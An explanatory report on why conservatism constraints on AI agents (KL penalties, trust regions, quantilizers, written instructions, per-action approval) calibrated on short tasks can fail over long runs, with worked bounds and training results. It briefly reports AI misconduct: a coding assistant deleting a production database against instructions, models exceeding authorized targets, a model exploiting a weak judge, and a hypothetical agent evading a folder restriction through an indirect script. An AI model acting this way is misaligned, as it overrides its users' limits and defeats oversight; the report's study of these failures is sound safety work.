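# Conservatism calibrated on short tasks in long-horizon AI agents

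## What it means to keep an agent near reference behavior

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to act, for example by running code, editing files, calling other software or sending messages. Most current agents use a language model that reads a text record of the task so far and produces the next action. The agent's policy is the rule for choosing an action from that record. It is usually probabilistic, so the same agent may act differently in the same situation. Each action is a step, though researchers variously count steps in tokens (words or fragments of words), tool calls or conversation turns. A run is the sequence of steps from the start of a task to its end, and the horizon, T, is the number of steps in a run.

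Developers usually want an agent to stay near behavior they already know and have reason to trust, rather than do whatever scores best. This trusted behavior, called the reference policy, might be that of human programmers, the language model before its last stage of training, or the agent itself during testing. Conservatism here means any constraint that keeps an agent close to its reference policy. Calibration means using measured behavior on a set of tasks to choose the strength of the constraint or to judge it adequate.

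Suppose a coding agent's instructions allow it to edit only the files in a project's billing folder. The developers try the agent on a few hundred tasks of about 20 steps each, where a step is one tool call. They see almost no edits outside the folder and release it. Customers then give it jobs that take 2,000 steps. The developers have calibrated the agent at T = 20 steps and deployed it at T = 2,000, and it is not obvious how well its behavior on the short tasks predicts its behavior on the long ones.

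A hundred separate 20-step jobs also add up to 2,000 steps, but the agent begins each job with a clean record. In a single long run, every step starts from the results of the earlier ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, makes a similar distinction when it measures task length. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because anyone could split the work into independent pieces.

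### How long agents run today

Most runs are still short. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the median turn in its coding agent, Claude Code, lasted about 45 seconds. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The growth was in the longest turns. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, then fell back somewhat. These figures date from February 2026 and cover interactive sessions, with a person at hand.

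Later in the year, the longest agent runs grew much longer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes models that may act over hours, days or weeks. Hu's *Harness-of-Harness* (2026) reports a deployment of several days in which coding agents went through more than 70 cycles of planning, coding and testing without human intervention and produced a playable first-person-shooter game. According to Direct Message News' *Anthropic reported that Claude agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), dozens of Claude agents worked largely autonomously for about eleven days to put the theorem's proof into a form that a computer can check. Udinmwen's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (2026) notes that this took only limited human guidance. Because dozens of agents shared the work, any one of them may have run for less than eleven days.

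Clock time is also a loose guide to T. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model takes about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, takes about 75. The drop could come from fewer steps or faster ones. If each step is a tool call that takes ten seconds, the 20-step test in the example lasts a little over three minutes and the 2,000-step job lasts about five and a half hours, which is long for Claude Code in February but short compared with the multi-day projects.

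METR's main metric, the time horizon, measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long the agent runs. It is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, at which an agent succeeds with a given probability, usually 50%. When agents can do a task, they typically finish it several times faster than people, partly because they take fewer actions. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the 50% horizon at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR considered estimates above 16 hours unreliable on the task suite it was then using.

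METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) in November 2026. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, though most of the human times are estimates. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style extrapolations with internal data from OpenAI and Google and found that the extrapolated horizons, at 80% success, were 33 and 41 times longer than those the companies see on their own tasks. That gap matters a lot for forecasts of automation but less here, because an agent that fails at a 2,000-step job has still taken all 2,000 steps, and the constraint had to hold throughout.

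### Measuring distance from the reference

In a simplified example, the coding agent has two possible actions at one step, editing inside the billing folder or editing outside it. The reference policy edits outside the folder 1% of the time, and the agent does so 10% of the time. The total variation distance between them, which always lies between 0 and 1, is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Here it is 0.09.

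The KL divergence takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of each action, then averages over actions using the agent's own probabilities:

KL(agent || reference) = 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.99) + 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.01) ≈ 0.144

The divergence is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. It can be read as the average evidence per step, for an observer watching the agent act, that the actions come from the agent rather than the reference. It is zero only when the two policies are identical, and it has no upper limit.

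Swapping the two policies gives a different quantity, KL(reference || agent), which averages with the reference's probabilities. The difference becomes stark as the reference's chance of an outside edit shrinks:

| Reference edits outside | Agent edits outside | Total variation | KL(agent \|\| reference) | KL(reference \|\| agent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.09 | 0.144 | 0.071 |
| 0.01% | 9.01% | 0.09 | 0.527 | 0.094 |
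| never | 9% | 0.09 | infinite | 0.094 |

Total variation is the same in every row. KL(agent || reference) grows without bound as the reference becomes less likely to take the agent's action, while the reverse divergence barely changes. Designers who want to rule out alien behavior therefore use KL(agent || reference). *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues for this choice on the grounds that a bad outcome that is impossible under the reference stays impossible under any agent at a finite KL divergence from it. The paper also proves that a cap on total variation works badly even when the reference is perfectly trustworthy. Under such a cap, only actions that are optimal for the agent's own objective gain probability, and the constraint was needed because that objective might be flawed.

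However, the preferred direction, KL(agent || reference), can give only a small penalty for dropping a good habit, even though it gives an infinite one for adding an action the reference never takes. If the reference runs the test suite before finishing a job half the time and the agent never does, the divergence at that step is ln 2, about 0.69 nats, regardless of how useful the testing was.

An agent that stays near an approximation of trusted behavior can still be far from the trusted behavior itself. Suppose human programmers never edit outside the folder, a model trained to imitate them gives such an edit a 0.5% probability, and the agent copies the model exactly. The agent is then at zero distance from the model, and KL(programmers || model) is only 0.005, but KL(agent || programmers) is infinite. Cohen and colleagues show more generally that two policies can both be arbitrarily close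 to a third and infinitely far from each other.

### Four forms of conservatism

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding it for results. To discourage strange ways of earning reward, designers usually add a KL penalty, which subtracts from the reward a multiple of the agent's divergence from a reference. For language models, the reference is typically the model before this training. Designers calibrate the multiplier by trial, because the agent drifts into odd behavior on the training tasks if the multiplier is too low and learns nothing if it is too high. Cohen and colleagues ran into both problems when they trained a model on conversations of 256 tokens. With a constant penalty per token, the penalty became negligible by comparison once the agent found a strategy with high enough reward. When they raised the penalty enough to prevent that, the agent "never gets off the ground".

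A whole-run budget caps total KL divergence from the reference over the conversation, for example at 10 or 20 nats. A per-step limit instead restricts divergence at each step separately. Since KL adds up over steps, a budget of 20 nats over 256 tokens allows the same total as an average of about 0.08 nats per token. If the conversation is ten times as long, the budget still allows 20 nats, while the same per-token average allows 200.

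Imitation builds the reference into training, where the agent learns to predict what demonstrators would do so that it can act on its predictions. Developers can calibrate it by checking those predictions against demonstrations held back from training. A good score shows that the agent resembles its demonstrators in the situations they encountered. The score also reflects the less protective direction of KL, because fitting demonstrations keeps KL(demonstrator || imitator) small but can leave some probability on actions that no demonstrator would take. Cohen and colleagues favor a more cautious imitator, which considers every plausible model of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks a human for help. In theory, these requests become rare over time, but no one had a practical approximation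 of the method when Cohen and colleagues wrote.

Written instructions, such as "edit only files in the billing folder", are the most familiar way to keep an agent near reference behavior. The implicit reference policy is the behavior of someone who understands the instruction and follows it, and calibration consists of counting violations. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines compliance as the fraction of test tasks in which a language model acting as judge finds no breach of a set of constraints. Developers run similar tests before release. OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond their authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal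 tasks for Codex, its coding agent, in which the new model drew about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as the old one. Each of these results applies only to tasks of the length and kind tested. Violations in deployment can cause serious damage. Rabanser and colleagues cite the coding assistant of the company Replit, which deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

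The last form is approval of single actions, where a person or a program allows or blocks each proposed step. Claude Code asks the user for approval by default, but in practice users decide how much to approve by hand. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them, and that this share rose above 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users still monitored the agent, interrupting it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. Across Anthropic's wider customer traffic, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. One reason Anthropic gives is that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Few people would also review 2,000 steps as carefully as they reviewed the first 20.

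Each of these constraints can also fail by being too tight. A strong enough KL penalty stops all learning. A cautious imitator whose plausible models disagree about everything would only ask for help, and a coding agent confined to the billing folder cannot fix a billing bug whose cause lies in a shared library. When OpenAI restored access to a long-running model it had paused, it started with deliberately conservative safeguards and kept tuning them to interrupt less. Developers have good reason to loosen constraints, since an agent that does no work is useless, but they tend to loosen them about as far as the test tasks permit, which leaves little margin for runs unlike those tasks.

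### What can happen to a constraint over a long run

A constraint weakens if the agent becomes more likely to deviate at each step as the run goes on. The coding agent might have a 0.1% chance of making an outside edit at each of its first 20 steps and a 1% chance at each step after the thousandth, perhaps because the instruction is now far back in its record. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and it trained them specifically to counter this.

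A constraint compounds if deviation per step stays constant but its consequences accumulate. If the chance of an outside edit is 0.1% at every step, independent of the other steps, the chance of at least one is about 2% in a 20-step run and about 86% in a 2,000-step run. An agent that would score 98% for compliance on the short tasks would therefore score under 14% on the long ones without having become any less careful. Some of this difference comes only from the number of steps, since a hundred separate short jobs would produce as many outside edits on average. But in a long run, later work can also depend on an earlier error. If the agent alters a shared library at step 300 and builds on the altered version from then on, that single error may affect most of the work by the end.

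A constraint changes character if measured deviation stays small while the behavior it permits becomes a different kind of behavior. For example, the agent might never directly edit a file outside the billing folder, but at step 900 write a script inside it that rewrites configuration files elsewhere whenever the nightly build runs. A count of the agent's edits outside the folder would be zero, and each step, taken alone, is something a competent programmer might do.

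More than one of these can occur in the same run, and a clean result on 20-step tasks rules out none of them. Each requires different evidence to detect. Developers can detect weakening by measuring the agent at step 1,500 as well as at step 15. They can calculate how many deviations accumulate through compounding without a long run, if they have a good estimate of the per-step rate and some reason to think it constant. Even a complete record of outside edits over all 2,000 steps would not reveal a change of character, because the deviation lies in something the developers were not measuring.

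## How limits on each step add up over a run

A per-step limit applies to one action at a time, but developers usually care about risk over the whole run, such as how much more likely the agent is than the reference to delete a customer's data at some point in a 2,000-step job. A few standard results in probability theory convert a per-step limit into a limit on the whole run, but the guarantees they give quickly become too weak to be useful as the number of steps, T, grows.

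### From one step to a whole run

The probability of any particular run is a long product. At each step the policy picks an action with some probability, given the record so far, and the environment (the file system, the test suite, a user) then responds with some probability of its own. To compare the agent with the reference on a given run, divide one product by the other. The environment's factors cancel, because it responds in the same way to the same action whichever policy took it. What remains is the ratio of the two policies' probabilities at each step, all multiplied together. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and averaging over the runs that the agent produces gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

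KL over whole runs = average KL at step 1 + average KL at step 2 + … + average KL at step T

If the divergence never exceeds ε nats at any step, the total is at most Tε. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, write out the proof for the tokens of a language model, with the two policies in the opposite order. The rule holds even when later steps depend on earlier ones, but the divergence at each step must be averaged over records that the agent itself produces. A developer who instead measures the agent's divergence on replayed sessions by human programmers may get a sum that is far too low.

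Total variation distance adds up more crudely. If it is at most ε at each step, no event's probability over a run of T steps can differ between the agent and the reference by more than T × ε. To see why, suppose the two work on identical copies of the same job, with their random choices linked so that they agree as often as possible. At each step, if their records still match, they pick different actions with probability at most ε. The chance that their records differ by the end of the run is therefore at most T × ε. An event can happen in one copy and not the other only if the records differ, so the event's probability can differ by at most the same amount.

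This worst-case count treats two runs as completely different once they diverge, even if they differ only in a variable's name. With ε = 0.001, it limits the difference to 0.02 over 20 steps, but by 1,000 steps it no longer limits the difference at all.

Pinsker's inequality limits total variation to at most the square root of half the KL divergence. This limit is often loose. In the earlier example where the agent raised its rate of outside edits from 1% to 10%, the KL divergence was 0.144 nats, which gives a limit of 0.27, but the actual total variation was 0.09. Over a run, adding up the KL before converting gives a limit of √(Tε/2), which grows only with the square root of T, whereas converting each step first and then adding gives T × √(ε/2), which grows in proportion to T.

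### A hundredth of a nat per step

Suppose the coding agent's divergence from its reference is limited to 0.01 nats at every tool call, which is fairly strict. If the reference edits outside the billing folder 1% of the time at some step, the agent can do so at most about 2.7% of the time.

Over a 20-step test the total is at most 0.2 nats. By Pinsker, no event can be more than 32 percentage points likelier under the agent than under the reference. (Converting each step first would have given 141 points, which is no limit at all.) Thirty-two points is not much comfort if the event is the deletion of a production database, but for rare events there is a sharper calculation. Sort all possible runs into those where the deletion happens and those where it doesn't. Grouping outcomes together can never increase KL divergence, so the divergence between these two-way splits must also fit within 0.2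 nats. If the deletion has probability q under the reference and p under the agent, then

p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ 0.2

With q at one in a million, the largest p that satisfies this is about 2.2%. The agent can therefore become about 22,000 times more likely to delete the database while staying within a limit that looked strict at each step. This is possible because KL divergence weights the logarithm of each probability ratio by the agent's own probability. The logarithm for deletion is about 10 nats, but it is weighted by 2.2%, so it adds only about 0.22 nats to the divergence.

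| Steps | Total KL (nats) | Largest change in any event's probability (Pinsker) | Ceiling for a one-in-a-million event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 7 points | 0.16% |
| 20 | 0.2 | 32 points | 2.2% |
| 200 | 2 | no limit | 18% |
| 1,000 | 10 | no limit | 76% |
| 2,000 | 20 | no limit | no limit |

The Pinsker bound stops being informative at 200 steps, when the total reaches 2 nats. The agent's runs and the reference's still overlap then, but the inequality is too weak to show it. The bound on the deletion remains informative for longer, until the total reaches ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8 nats, which takes about 1,380 steps. An agent that always deletes the database, and otherwise behaves as the reference does on the one run in a million where this happens, is at exactly that distance. A limit of 0.01 nats per step therefore places no bound on the probability of deletion over the 2,000-step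 job.

These figures use the generous assumption that the reference's chance of deleting the database is one in a million per run, however long the run is. If the reference instead has a one-in-a-million chance at each step, its risk grows with the length of the run. The ceiling is then 3.1% at 20 steps, and after roughly 720 steps the bound no longer limits the risk.

What counts as a step matters even more. The figures above apply the limit to each tool call. If the limit were 0.01 nats per token instead, the bound on the deletion would no longer rule anything out after about 1,380 tokens, or a couple of pages of text.

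An agent could stay far below this ceiling. It could use its hundredth of a nat at every step to favor shorter variable names, for example, and never come near the database. To approach the ceiling, something has to push the agent toward the event, and a later part of this report covers how an optimizer does this with a fixed budget. But a clean result at 20 steps gives no assurance at 2,000 under the same per-step limit. Developers could restore the 20-step guarantee by tightening the limit a hundredfold, to 0.0001 nats per step. The agent could then raise the probability of an action from 1% to only about 1.14% at any one step, which leaves it little room to do the job better than the reference does.

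### Choosing among the reference's own actions

Another way to keep an agent near its reference is to let the agent choose only among actions the reference suggests. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed this kind of agent in a 2016 paper and called it a quantilizer. A quantilizer ranks the reference's possible actions by how well they serve its objective, keeps the top fraction q, and samples from those in proportion to their probabilities under the reference. With q = 0.1, it samples from the best tenth of what the reference might do.

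The kept actions had a tenth of the probability and now have all of it, so each becomes ten times as likely and every other action drops to zero. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that, in general, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely. The expected harm from a choice is therefore at most ten times what it would be under the reference, or a hundred times if q = 0.01. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents this as Taylor's main guarantee. The guarantee covers harms that the designers never thought of, provided that the reference rarely causes them.

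The guarantee covers only one choice. An agent that quantilizes at every step can multiply a risk by up to 10 each time, and so by up to 10 to the power T over a run of T steps. In the earlier example, the agent writes a script that rewrites configuration files outside the billing folder. If the script takes six edits to build and the reference makes each edit a tenth of the time, the reference builds the whole script in one run in a million. But if each edit makes up the top-scoring tenth at its step, the quantilizer builds the script in every run.

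Not every risk grows this fast. Suppose the harm is a single outside edit, and the reference has a 0.1% chance of making it at each step regardless of what came before. The quantilizer then has at most a 1% chance of making it at each step. Over 20 steps, the risk is about 2% for the reference and at most about 18% for the quantilizer, roughly a ninefold increase. The factor of 10 to the power T applies to harms that the agent builds from many ordinary-looking parts, and long runs give it more room to do that.

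A quantilizer that chooses a whole plan once and then carries it out multiplies any risk by at most 10, whether the plan has 20 steps or 2,000. Carey takes this approach in three computer games by treating an agent's complete policy as a single action. The agents had access only to a flawed score. In one game, the score rewarded a simulated hopping robot for how far it leaned forward, when the real aim was to travel without falling. Carey ranked several hundred to several thousand recorded human games by the flawed score and trained agents to imitate the best fraction. In all three games, these agents did better at the real aim than agents trained to maximize the flawed score. Compared with agents that imitated all the recordings, they did clearly better only in the hopping game, at q = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two. The factor of 1/q did not strictly apply to the trained agents,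 because they learned to copy the selected games action by action and so only approximated a true quantilizer.

Choosing among whole plans can be computationally feasible. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* addresses this by quantilizing over policies in a Markov decision process, a standard model in which the next situation depends only on the present situation and action. Its algorithm's running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem, but it needs a finite list of situations. A coding agent's situation is its entire record, and there are far too many possible records to list. The agent would also have to judge how well a 2,000-step plan serves the customer before opening the first file.

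Best-of-n sampling is the practical relative of this idea. The reference produces n candidates, a scoring rule ranks them, and the system uses the best one. To find the cost in KL, suppose no two candidates ever tie and give each possible candidate its percentile rank u under the reference, from 0 to 1. The best of n draws has rank u with density n × uⁿ⁻¹, while a single draw has density 1. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio gives

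KL(best-of-n || reference) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

or 1.40 nats for n = 10. When candidates can tie, or when there are only a limited number of them, the formula overstates the cost. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) treats it as an upper bound, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives examples in which the exact divergence levels off as n grows.

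The density ratio never exceeds n, so best-of-10 also multiplies any risk by at most 10. A one-in-a-million event rises to at most one in 100,000 under best-of-10, whereas a KL limit of 1.40 nats, the same divergence as best-of-10, would alone let it rise to about 13%. These worst cases differ by a factor of roughly 10,000 because a KL limit bounds the average log ratio, while best-of-10 bounds the largest ratio.

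Both advantages shrink with repetition. Best-of-10 sampling at each of 20 steps can produce 28 nats of KL divergence, while best-of-10 over complete 20-step runs still produces 1.40. But sampling complete runs requires doing the whole job ten times and discarding nine results. That works for writing code in a sandbox but is impossible for sending emails to customers.

### Trust regions during training

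The same arithmetic applies when a language model is trained with reinforcement learning. One version of the model, called the rollout policy, writes a batch of responses. The training software then uses this batch to adjust the model several times, each time estimating how the adjustment will change the expected reward. Because the responses came from the rollout policy, the estimate is reliable only while the adjusted model still behaves much like that policy. A trust region is a limit on how far the model may move from the rollout policy before it has to write new responses.

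This anchor, the rollout policy, is different from a long-term reference policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning began. The long-term reference can stay fixed through thousands of updates, while the rollout policy changes with the model. A model that stays close to its rollout policy at every update can therefore still end up far from the long-term reference.

Li and colleagues examine how large the error in the reward estimate can be. Let δ be the largest divergence at any token, measured as KL(rollout || updated model), the reverse of the direction used so far. By token t, the distribution of text written by the updated model may differ from the rollout policy's by up to t − 1 times the per-token total variation. The distribution of the next token can then shift by up to the per-token total variation. Multiplying these two shifts and adding over all T tokens gives a bound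 on the error that grows with T squared. After including the constants and applying Pinsker's inequality, the classical bound is T(T − 1)δ.

With δ = 0.0001 nats and a maximum reward of 1, this bound is 0.04 for a 20-token response, 0.99 for a 100-token response, and 1,677 for a 4,096-token response. A developer who checked the bound on short outputs would find it reassuring, but it would be meaningless for a long chain of reasoning because it would far exceed the maximum reward.

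Li and colleagues get a much smaller bound by adding up the KL before applying Pinsker, as in the coding example. Their bound grows with T to the power 1.5 and equals 35 in the same case. If the divergence summed over the whole response is only 0.01 nats, meaning that most tokens barely differ, another of their bounds gives 8.2, or 4.1 with measured total variation in place of Pinsker's estimate. They describe these bounds as the first meaningful guarantees for long responses, but 4.1 is still more than the maximum reward. To bring the bound of 35 down to 1, δ would have to be 35 times smaller.

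These bounds all use the maximum divergence over every context the model might reach, which can be high even when the average is low. Li and colleagues prove this with an example. Suppose two policies diverge by 1 nat in one context, which occurs with probability p, and are identical in all others. The average total is p, which can be arbitrarily small, while the maximum remains 1. For the coding agent, the rare context might be a job in which the billing bug is in a shared library. If that happens in one test in 10,000, an average over a few hundred short tests will almost certainly miss it.

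An average is informative about the mix of situations it came from. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove a bound that needs only the average total variation summed over a response and is proportional to that sum. A context that the policy almost never reaches can do little harm to the expected reward. But a rare context can become common when the mix changes. For example, a 2,000-step job might reach the shared library in one run in three.

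Trust Region Masking, the method Li and colleagues propose, excludes a whole response from the update if any of its tokens exceeds the limit. In their experiments on mathematics problems with an 8-billion-parameter model, this kept training stable while the usual method degraded. But the limit was 0.05 nats per token, 500 times the value in the calculations above, so the bounds cannot explain the stability. Excluding responses also doesn't guarantee that the bounds hold, because they require the limit to hold in every reachable context, and a high acceptance rate is only evidence that it does. The method also excludes long responses more often, since they have more tokens that might exceed the limit, and Li and colleagues suggest variants to correct for this.

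Qi and colleagues change how the trust region is measured. The dominant algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), computes the ratio between the new and old probabilities of the token the model sampled, and stops rewarding changes that take the ratio outside a band, typically from 0.8 to 1.2. PPO therefore blocks a rise from 0.01% to 1% because the ratio is 100, even though only about one percentage point of probability has moved. A fall from 99% to 80% moves 19 points, but PPO allows it because the ratio is 0.81. Their alternative, Divergence PPO (DPPO), estimates the total variation or KL divergence at each token and, once that estimate passes a limit, blocks updates that would move the model farther from the old one.

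They tested this on 1,460 mathematics problems that the starting model could already solve, so a sound training method should approach 100% accuracy. Methods with no trust region drifted and collapsed even at very low learning rates. So did a method whose trust region had a slightly wrong anchor. The software that generates responses and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities from identical weights, and this method measured distance from the training software's version of the old policy instead of the version that had written the text. DPPO also collapsed when its anchor was moved in the same way. In a further test, Qi and colleagues traced the instability to at most 0.5% of updates, which all made large cuts to the probability of tokens in low-scoring responses and were too few to noticeably affect an average over all updates.

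### Stricter limits early, and a running budget

A divergence at one token can affect every token after it, so early divergences can have larger effects than late ones. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound that weights the divergence at token t in proportion to T − t, the number of tokens still to come. A uniform limit doesn't account for a token's position or for earlier divergence. The fiftieth token has the same limit however far the first 49 diverged from the rollout policy.

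Their method, CPPO, makes two changes to DPPO. The first is a per-token limit that loosens along the response. In the smaller models, it rises steadily from a total variation of 0.15 at the start to about 0.19 at the end. The second is a cumulative prefix budget, which caps the average divergence over every opening stretch of the response. In one setting this cap is 0.015, a tenth of the initial per-token limit. Suppose the first nine tokens each diverge by 0.03, well inside that limit. Leaving aside the small position weights, they have used 0.27 out of an allowance of 0.285 (an initial 0.15, plus 0.015 for each token so far). The tenth token may then diverge by only 0.015, and CPPO ignores any update that would take it farther.

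Because the cap applies at every point in the response, the model cannot diverge heavily at the start and offset this with thousands of later tokens that diverge little. A cap on the average over the finished response would allow that.

Mao and colleagues trained four models on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested them on three years of the AIME, an American high-school competition. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at each method's best checkpoint, all within the same training budget. GRPO is a common variant of PPO that clips ratios in the usual way.

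| Model | GRPO | Trust Region Masking (maximum rule) | DPPO | CPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 27.9 | 25.2 | 28.2 | 31.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 8.9 | 9.7 | 10.9 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 24.0 | 26.7 | 28.9 | 31.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 38.2 | 20.3 | 49.2 | 54.8 |

DPPO and CPPO used the same divergence measure and the same basic limit, so their results differ because of how CPPO distributes the allowed divergence. Either of CPPO's two changes alone improved on DPPO. When Mao and colleagues kept the same set of limits but shuffled them among positions, the results got worse, which is good evidence that stricter limits early in a response help. The largest gain came in the run with the longest responses, up to 16,000 tokens. That fits the theory, but that run also used the largest model, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of response length from that of model size. Trust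 Region Masking did very badly in that run, perhaps because it rejects long responses more often.

CPPO's budget grows with every token, so it is not a whole-run budget in the earlier sense. Over a response of 8,000 tokens, the per-token divergences may add up to more than 100, although a sum of 1 already makes the total variation bound uninformative. The theoretical error bound also still grows with T squared. For the settings just described, it is about eight times tighter than under a uniform limit, but at 8,000 tokens it is still several hundred thousand, while the maximum reward is 1. Mao and colleagues could derive the right form for the constraint mathematically, but they had to set its numerical values through experiments on responses of the intended length.

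### Training without a fixed reference

None of these methods keeps the model near where it started. Designers have relied on the KL penalty toward a long-term reference to do that. The penalty is still standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model, trained to predict people's preferences, supplies the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a typical setup in which the penalty applies to each token and the reward usually comes once, at the end of the response.

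By the chain rule, the token penalties add up to the penalty multiplier, β, times the KL divergence of the whole response. When the reward is capped, a β chosen on short responses is therefore stricter per token on long ones. Suppose the reward is at most 1 and β is 0.001. The model then never gains by diverging more than 1,000 nats in total. Over 20 tokens, that allows an average of 50 nats per token, which is hardly a constraint. Over 16,000 tokens, it allows an average of about 0.06 nats per token, somewhat less than the 0.08 allowed by Cohen and colleagues' 20-nat budget.

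In training for reasoning, where a program checks whether the final answer is right, the penalty has become optional. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), which trains models on tasks without checkable answers, also sets it to zero by default. The objectives in Qi and colleagues and in Mao and colleagues include a trust region around the rollout policy but no term for the starting model. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) test their method with and without the penalty in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*. None of these papers describes the full training procedure for a leading company's released model, or trains agents to use tools over long runs. They are evidence that researchers now treat the penalty as optional, but much weaker evidence about agents that run for days.

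The main argument for dropping the unlimited penalty is that it blocks new behavior as well as alien actions. According to *CARE-RFT* (2026), it keeps the model being trained away from tokens that the reference model hardly ever uses, where the model being trained might find a new way to reason. In the paper's experiments, models trained without the penalty improved more on a mathematics benchmark.

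Jia and colleagues add that a fixed reference affects the training target however long training lasts. In theory, the ideal policy multiplies the reference's odds of a right answer over a wrong one by e^(1/β), which has 435 digits when β = 0.001. Their measurements suggest that the penalty matters less in practice than either argument implies. Removing it from GRPO raised the average score over five benchmarks from 59.87% to 60.27%, though some scores fell. When they also used their own method of allocating rewards, the version with the penalty scored slightly higher, at 66.53% against 65.65%.

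There is also evidence that the penalty often fails to serve its main purpose. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges* trained a model to score well with a weaker judge model and used a stronger judge to check whether the answers had improved. The trained model learned to exploit the weaker judge's mistakes. The paper tested four penalty strengths from 0.001 to 0.1, and the model exploited those mistakes about as much at each strength as it did with no penalty.

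Dropping the penalty still has drawbacks. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that at β = 0 the objective does not refer to the original model, so nothing in it discourages the loss of earlier abilities. In the *CARE-RFT* experiments, the penalty preserved factual accuracy and the match between a model's confidence and how often it was right. A loss of either would not show up in a score on mathematics problems.

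Some designers keep a penalty for moving away from a reference model but periodically replace the reference with the current model. This weakens the constraint. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that if each round of training reaches its ideal policy, i rounds with penalty multiplier β and a fresh reference each time produce the same policy as one round with multiplier β/i and the original reference. Ten rounds therefore reduce the effective penalty to a tenth of its original strength. In the paper's RLHF experiments, resetting the reference still worked better than keeping the original and lowering β on the matching schedule. The paper's proposed explanation is that a recent reference keeps the model in a region where the reward model has already proved accurate.

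Without a long-term reference, only the change in each update is limited, and these changes can add up over many updates much as they do over many steps. If each update can change the model's next-token probabilities in some context by a total variation of 0.001, a thousand updates in the same direction can move all the probability to different tokens. PPO's clipping does not guarantee even that limit because, as Jia and colleagues note, it only removes the incentive for large changes to the probabilities of the tokens that the model sampled.

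## Compounding error in imitation learning

The chain rule requires measurements on records that the agent itself produces, but developers who train an agent by imitation usually check how well it predicts a demonstrator's actions in situations the demonstrator reached. The gap between these two measurements may be negligible over 20 steps and very large over 2,000. Researchers in robotics and learning theory have worked out how fast the gap can grow with T, and their answers range from no growth to exponential growth, depending on the assumptions.

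### Behavior cloning and the square of T

The simplest form of imitation learning is behavior cloning. Developers record an expert doing a task, then train a model, called the learner, to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation, treating each situation and action as a separate training example. The "expert" is whoever the learner is trained to imitate, and need not be especially good at the task.

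Ordinary supervised learning assumes that a model will see the same mix of examples in use as in training. This assumption fails for a learner that acts, because its own actions partly determine what it sees next. One mistake can then lead to others, which is called compounding error. Suppose the coding agent leaves a half-finished merge in the billing folder. If human programmers always finish their merges, no demonstration shows how to continue from there. The agent has to guess, and a bad guess puts it in a situation even less like the demonstrations.

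Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the loss from compounding error can grow with the square of the horizon. Let e be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the situations the expert reaches. Developers estimate e when they check predictions against held-out demonstrations. If the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, the learner's total loss over a run of T steps exceeds the expert's by at most T² × e. One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make an error, and the other from the number of later steps that an error can spoil.

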